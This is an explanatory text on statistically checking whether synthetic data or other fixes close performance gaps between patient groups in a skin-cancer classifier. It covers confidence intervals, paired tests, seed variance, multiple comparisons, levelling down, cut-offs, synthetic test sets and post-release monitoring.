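Kulynych and colleagues argue that developers turn to synthetic data because they have too little data from a group, and for the same reason can't check whether the synthetic data helped. For example, a hospital might add synthetic examples and see better results on its own patients, but the improvement could disappear or even reverse in a clinic with different patients. Reweighting and other remedies have the same problem.

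The solution is a small test set of real examples, which needs far fewer examples than training does. Suppose the developers obtain 400 more malignant lesions from B. Training on all of them would triple the 200 assumed earlier but leave only the original 100 for testing. It seems better to fill the test set first and train on whatever arrives later.

If no new lesions are available, developers can use cross-validation. They split B's training patients into five parts, train five models on four parts each, and test each model on the part left out of its training. This provides another 200 malignant lesions for testing, but they all come from the original clinics, so the results are weak evidence about patients elsewhere.

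### How precise 100 lesions are

An approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If developers repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. With 100 malignant lesions from B, the 78% has an interval of 70% to 86%. A's 90% rests on 900 lesions, so its interval is only 88% to 92%. The gap combines both uncertainties:

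0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.041² + 0.010²) = 0.12 ± 0.08.

The original gap could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from B, so testing more patients from A would hardly help. Halving the width of B's interval takes four times as many lesions:

| Malignant lesions from B | Margin around 78% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 8 points |
| 400 | ± 4 points |
| 1,600 | ± 2 points |

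### Counting the lesions that changed

B's new rate of 84% has an interval of 77% to 91%, which overlaps the old one. This doesn't settle whether the classifier improved, because both models were tested on the same lesions. A paired test uses that fact. Suppose the results for B's 100 malignant lesions are these:

| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 74 | 4 |
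| Old model misses | 10 | 12 |

The 86 lesions on which the models agree can't be used to tell which is better. Of the other 14, the new model catches 10 that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one caught. If the models were equally good, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would be 0.18. This is the p-value, which researchers usually want to be below 0.05.

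With 400 lesions and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 16 and the p-value about 0.002. The 95% interval for the gain would narrow from between −1 and 13 points to between 2 and 10.

The result on 100 lesions isn't evidence that the new images failed. Suppose that, out of all B's malignant lesions, the new images truly make the model catch 10% that it used to miss and miss 4% that it used to catch. Only about a quarter of test sets with 100 lesions would then give a p-value below 0.05, compared with about nine in ten test sets with 400. Developers should therefore report the interval and compare it with the smallest gain they consider useful, which was 3 points in the plan above.

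The gap narrows by B's change minus A's. Suppose the new model catches 20 of A's lesions that the old one missed, and misses 20 that the old one caught. A's rate stays the same, so the gap narrows by an estimated 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13, nearly the same as the interval for B's gain.

### How much the seed moves a gap

The paired test compares two particular models, so it can't show whether the new data caused the difference or one model had a luckier training run. Gaps between groups can vary much more from run to run than overall performance does.

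Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The word error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The 95% interval for a single run, which accounts only for chance variation in the test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. When the researchers enlarged their accent test set almost fourfold, the interval for one gap measure became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

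Ordinary validation didn't reveal the problem. The six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. Doubling and diversifying the training data reduced the variation on most measures but did not remove it.

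Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the cause by training small neural networks 50 times under each of several conditions. Over the course of training, the gap changed in nearly the same way in every run when they varied only the initial weights, but in almost unrelated ways when they varied only the order of the training data. The examples a model saw most recently strongly influence its predictions, and predictions for small groups change most easily. In an income-prediction task, high-earning women were the smallest group, and the share of them whose prediction changed during later training was almost twice as high as in any other group.

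Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap varied about as much between passes through the training data late in a single run as between separate runs. Developers can therefore get a rough idea of how unstable the gap is from a single run by measuring it after each of the last several passes. The networks in the study had one hidden layer and trained for 300 passes, so a large network fine-tuned for only a few passes may behave differently.

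Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation between training runs. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained models 16 times with the same seed, data and settings. Results still differed because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. One gap measure ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. In another experiment, a technique appeared to reduce bias amplification from 7.8% to 6.1% in a single pair of runs, but the average over 16 runs showed an increase from 7.4% to 8.7%. Only about a third of the 32 fairness papers they surveyed had used more than one run.

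Simple models can be much more stable. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) ran a correction method based on logistic regression 20 times, each with a different seed. Nearly all the group rates stayed the same, and the largest change was 0.005, in the false positive rate of the smallest age category. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so different training runs produce nearly the same model.

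Ginjala and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for neural networks. If two single runs differ by more than 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds, the difference is larger than seeds usually produce. If B's true positive rate has a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold is 5.5 points, so a 6-point gain from one run per arm would barely exceed it. With five runs per arm, the threshold for the difference between averages falls to 2.5 points. A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is rough.

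The comparison needs enough patients and enough seeds, because more of one can't make up for too few of the other. Developers can account for variation from both by recording, for each lesion, the share of an arm's five models that catch it, then comparing these shares between arms with a bootstrap that resamples both patients and training runs.

### Many subgroups and the largest gap

Developers who test 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they report as real. Developers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. Suppose four subgroups have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and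 0.05, so the first three changes count as significant.

This correction doesn't help if developers look at the results first and then test only the two groups that are furthest apart. Ginjala and colleagues therefore treat the difference between their two most extreme seeds only as a description, and rely on a separate test that doesn't single out an extreme pair.

The largest gap among many groups is also biased upwards, because chance makes some groups look better and others worse. Suppose the classifier catches exactly 85% of malignant lesions in every group. The largest measured gap would still average about this many points:

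| Malignant lesions per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 400 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A fix can therefore seem to work just because developers used a larger test set the second time. It can also seem to work if they pick the group with the worst results in one set of patients and test the new model on another set. Part of that group's poor results was probably due to chance, so the results will tend to improve even if the model doesn't. Developers can avoid this second problem by choosing the group in advance, or by using half of the patients to choose it and the other half to test both models.

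Shuffling the group labels shows how much of the variation in accuracy comes from small samples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, using ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The models' accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. The researchers then repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels across images and measured the variation again. For three of the four skin types they discuss, accuracy often varied as much on random groups of the same size as on the real ones. For type IV, with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. This would not be significant after a correction for four comparisons, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

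Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measure the largest difference across all combinations of attributes such as sex and race, because separate comparisons can hide a gap. In another invented test, the classifier catches these numbers of malignant lesions:

| | Under 55 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 18 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
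| Men | 22 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The rate is 80% for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but 72% for younger women and 88% for older women. If the true rate were 80% in all four combinations of sex and age, the largest gap would still average about 16 points by chance, which is the gap this test found. The result is a good reason to collect more test cases from younger women and older men, but it isn't enough evidence to report a gap.

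### Levelling down

A gap of 6 points can come about in two very different ways:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Change in cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 78% | 12 | |
| B improves | 90% | 84% | 6 | 6 more |
| A gets worse | 84% | 78% | 6 | 54 fewer |

The last row is an example of levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group or for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common fairness measures encourage this because they reward equality regardless of who benefits. Developers can equalise two groups' rates by changing the decisions the model is least certain about, and the measures don't prevent them from doing this only in the better-served group.

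In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained classifiers on CelebA's celebrity portraits with a penalty for unequal true positive rates. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap shrank, but accuracy fell in every group, including the worst-served one.

Their explanation is that a large network makes almost no errors on its training images in either group, so a penalty calculated on those images has no gap to correct. The gap on new images comes mainly from variance, which the penalty doesn't reduce. Anything that makes the network worse can still shrink the gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. Unrealistic synthetic images might also shrink the gap this way.

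Zietlow and colleagues also tried a method aimed at reducing variance. They used a GAN to edit existing faces into new training examples, and chose which groups to supplement by testing on held-out images. This was the only method they tested that improved results for the disadvantaged groups.

Chen, Li and colleagues found a different pattern in tabular data when they tested eight methods, including reweighting and a version of SMOTE, on 44 prediction tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount, relative to the variation between runs, in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, while the advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 25% to 62.5%. The methods mostly moved benefits from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group rather than making both worse off.

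The two results are compatible. Simple models of tabular data usually can't fit every training example, so a correction can trade one group's errors for the other's. Chen, Li and colleagues also avoided much of the trade-off by applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the other group kept its results, and overall accuracy was similar to when the method was applied to everyone. The share of people who received the favourable prediction rose by only 0.01 on average.

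As Gustafsson (2020) explains in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, the objection targets theories in which only equality is valuable in itself. Most egalitarians also value what people have, so they can say that a smaller gap is better in one respect and still reject a classifier that misses 54 more cancers. Gustafsson argues that the objection nevertheless limits how much weight they can give to inequality, at least on one way of measuring how bad it is.

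Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that, because decision systems make mistakes, people must check for structural injustice as well as ask whether the intended distribution is just. This is a reason to keep looking at differences between groups. If group B's cancers go undetected because clinics rarely photographed its members, the gap matters even when nobody can close it immediately.

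The plan in the previous section guards against levelling down, because it requires a gain for B and limits any loss for A. Developers should also report the gap next to both rates. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the worst-served group's accuracy and warn against relying on its true positive rate alone, since a classifier can raise that rate by flagging more people.

### How a cut-off creates or hides a gap

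The classifier gives each lesion a score and flags it if the score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose it ranks lesions equally well in both groups, but gives those from B lower scores. To be exact, let the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with malignant lesions averaging 2.5 points more than benign ones, and let every score in B be 0.51 lower than the equivalent score in A. These are the resulting rates, in per cent, at three cut-offs that apply to both groups:

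| Cut-off | True positives, A | True positives, B | Gap | False positives, A | False positives, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 78 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Medium | 96 | 90 | 6 | 24 | 11 |
| Low | 99 | 96 | 3 | 40 | 22 |

The model is the same in every row, yet the gap shrinks from 12 points to 3. A separate, lower cut-off for B would close the gap at the high setting, giving both groups a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 11%. In such a case, more images of B might be unnecessary.

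The same effect can look like a successful fix. Even without new data, developers could get the classifier to catch 84% of B's malignant lesions by lowering only B's cut-off, but this would raise B's false positive rate from about 4% to 7%. The plan is therefore to compare models at the same false positive rate in B. Developers should choose the cut-offs on held-out images and then apply them unchanged to the test set.

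In this example, the scores are poorly calibrated for at least one group, because the same score means a higher risk in B. But good calibration doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates. Suppose the classifier's estimates are exactly right in both groups, and it flags lesions with a risk above 50%:

| | Flagged lesions | Unflagged lesions | Share of cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 with a risk of 80% | 50 with a risk of 10% | 40 of 45, or 89% |
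| Group B | 40 with a risk of 60% | 60 with a risk of 20% | 24 of 36, or 67% |

Here the gap arises because the classifier separates dangerous lesions from harmless ones less clearly in B. Recalibration can't fix that, but better images or more training data might. Developers therefore need to check both calibration and ranking in each group before deciding what a gap means.

### Synthetic test sets

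If a group has too few real test cases, a generator could in principle produce more. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with the chest CT generator from their training experiments. They trained classifiers on real scans and tested them on three sets: a reference set of 71,037 real slices, a smaller set of 16,761 real slices, and 71,037 synthetic slices with the same mix of sex, age and diagnosis as the reference set.

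Seven subgroups were ranked by the classifiers' performance, measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient. The synthetic set gave the same order as the reference set, a rank correlation of 1.00. The small real set's rank correlation with the reference set was only 0.61.

The synthetic set was less reliable for measuring how well the classifiers did in each subgroup. The table shows the average distance from the reference result:

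| Subgroup's size in the small real set | Small real set | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using synthetic images to find subgroups that need attention, and measuring performance on real images wherever there are enough of them. They also advise choosing the cut-off on real data. Doing so reduced the difference between synthetic and real results in the overall test from 0.047 to 0.026.

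The perfect ranking is less impressive than it looks because the generator's training images must have included at least 65% of the reference slices. If a few patients in a small subgroup had unusual scans, the generator could reproduce their peculiarities, which would make the synthetic results match the reference. The small real set contained different patients, so it did not have this advantage.

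There is also less evidence than the number of slices suggests. The small real set has about 90 slices per patient, so a subgroup with fewer than 200 slices may include only two or three people. The synthetic slices also may not match the requested ages. A separate classifier agreed with the requested sex for 84% of the synthetic test slices, but with the requested age group for only 37%. Guessing among the five age groups would give 20%. Some of this disagreement may be due to errors by the age classifier.

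The most important limitation for anyone testing a fix is that the experiment only tested whether synthetic images rank subgroups correctly for one kind of classifier. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether synthetic images can rank different classifiers, which developers need in order to compare a model before and after rebalancing. Until someone shows this with a generator that has never seen the reference patients, synthetic tests are best used to decide where to collect real test cases.

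### Monitoring after release

A gap that has closed can reopen when clinics buy new cameras, different patients arrive or developers update the model. Before releasing each update, developers should run the same paired test on a fixed set of real patients. They should replace some of those patients from time to time, because a fixed set can't reveal changes in the population, and repeated use gradually makes it a poor guide to new patients.

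Measuring the true positive rate in use is harder, because doctors may examine tissue only from the lesions that the classifier flags. The cancers it misses then go unrecorded, and it can appear to have caught them all. Suppose 500 patients from B use the service in a year and 100 of them have a malignant lesion. The classifier flags 84 of these and 20 benign lesions, which leaves 396 unflagged lesions, 16 of them malignant. If doctors re-examined a random 100 of the unflagged lesions, they would find about four cancers, or between five and six if the true positive rate had fallen back to 78%. That difference is too small to detect reliably with a sample of 100.

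Developers may therefore have to combine data from several years or clinics, or follow up every patient from B. Meanwhile, they can watch for earlier signs, such as changes in the share of B's lesions that the classifier flags, the typical scores, or the number of blurred photographs. These signs can justify an earlier test, though they don't prove that the gap has changed.

Regular checks also need a planned limit on false alarms. When nothing is wrong, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm. Testing at the 0.4% level each month would keep the yearly chance near 5%, but it would take longer to detect a real decline.
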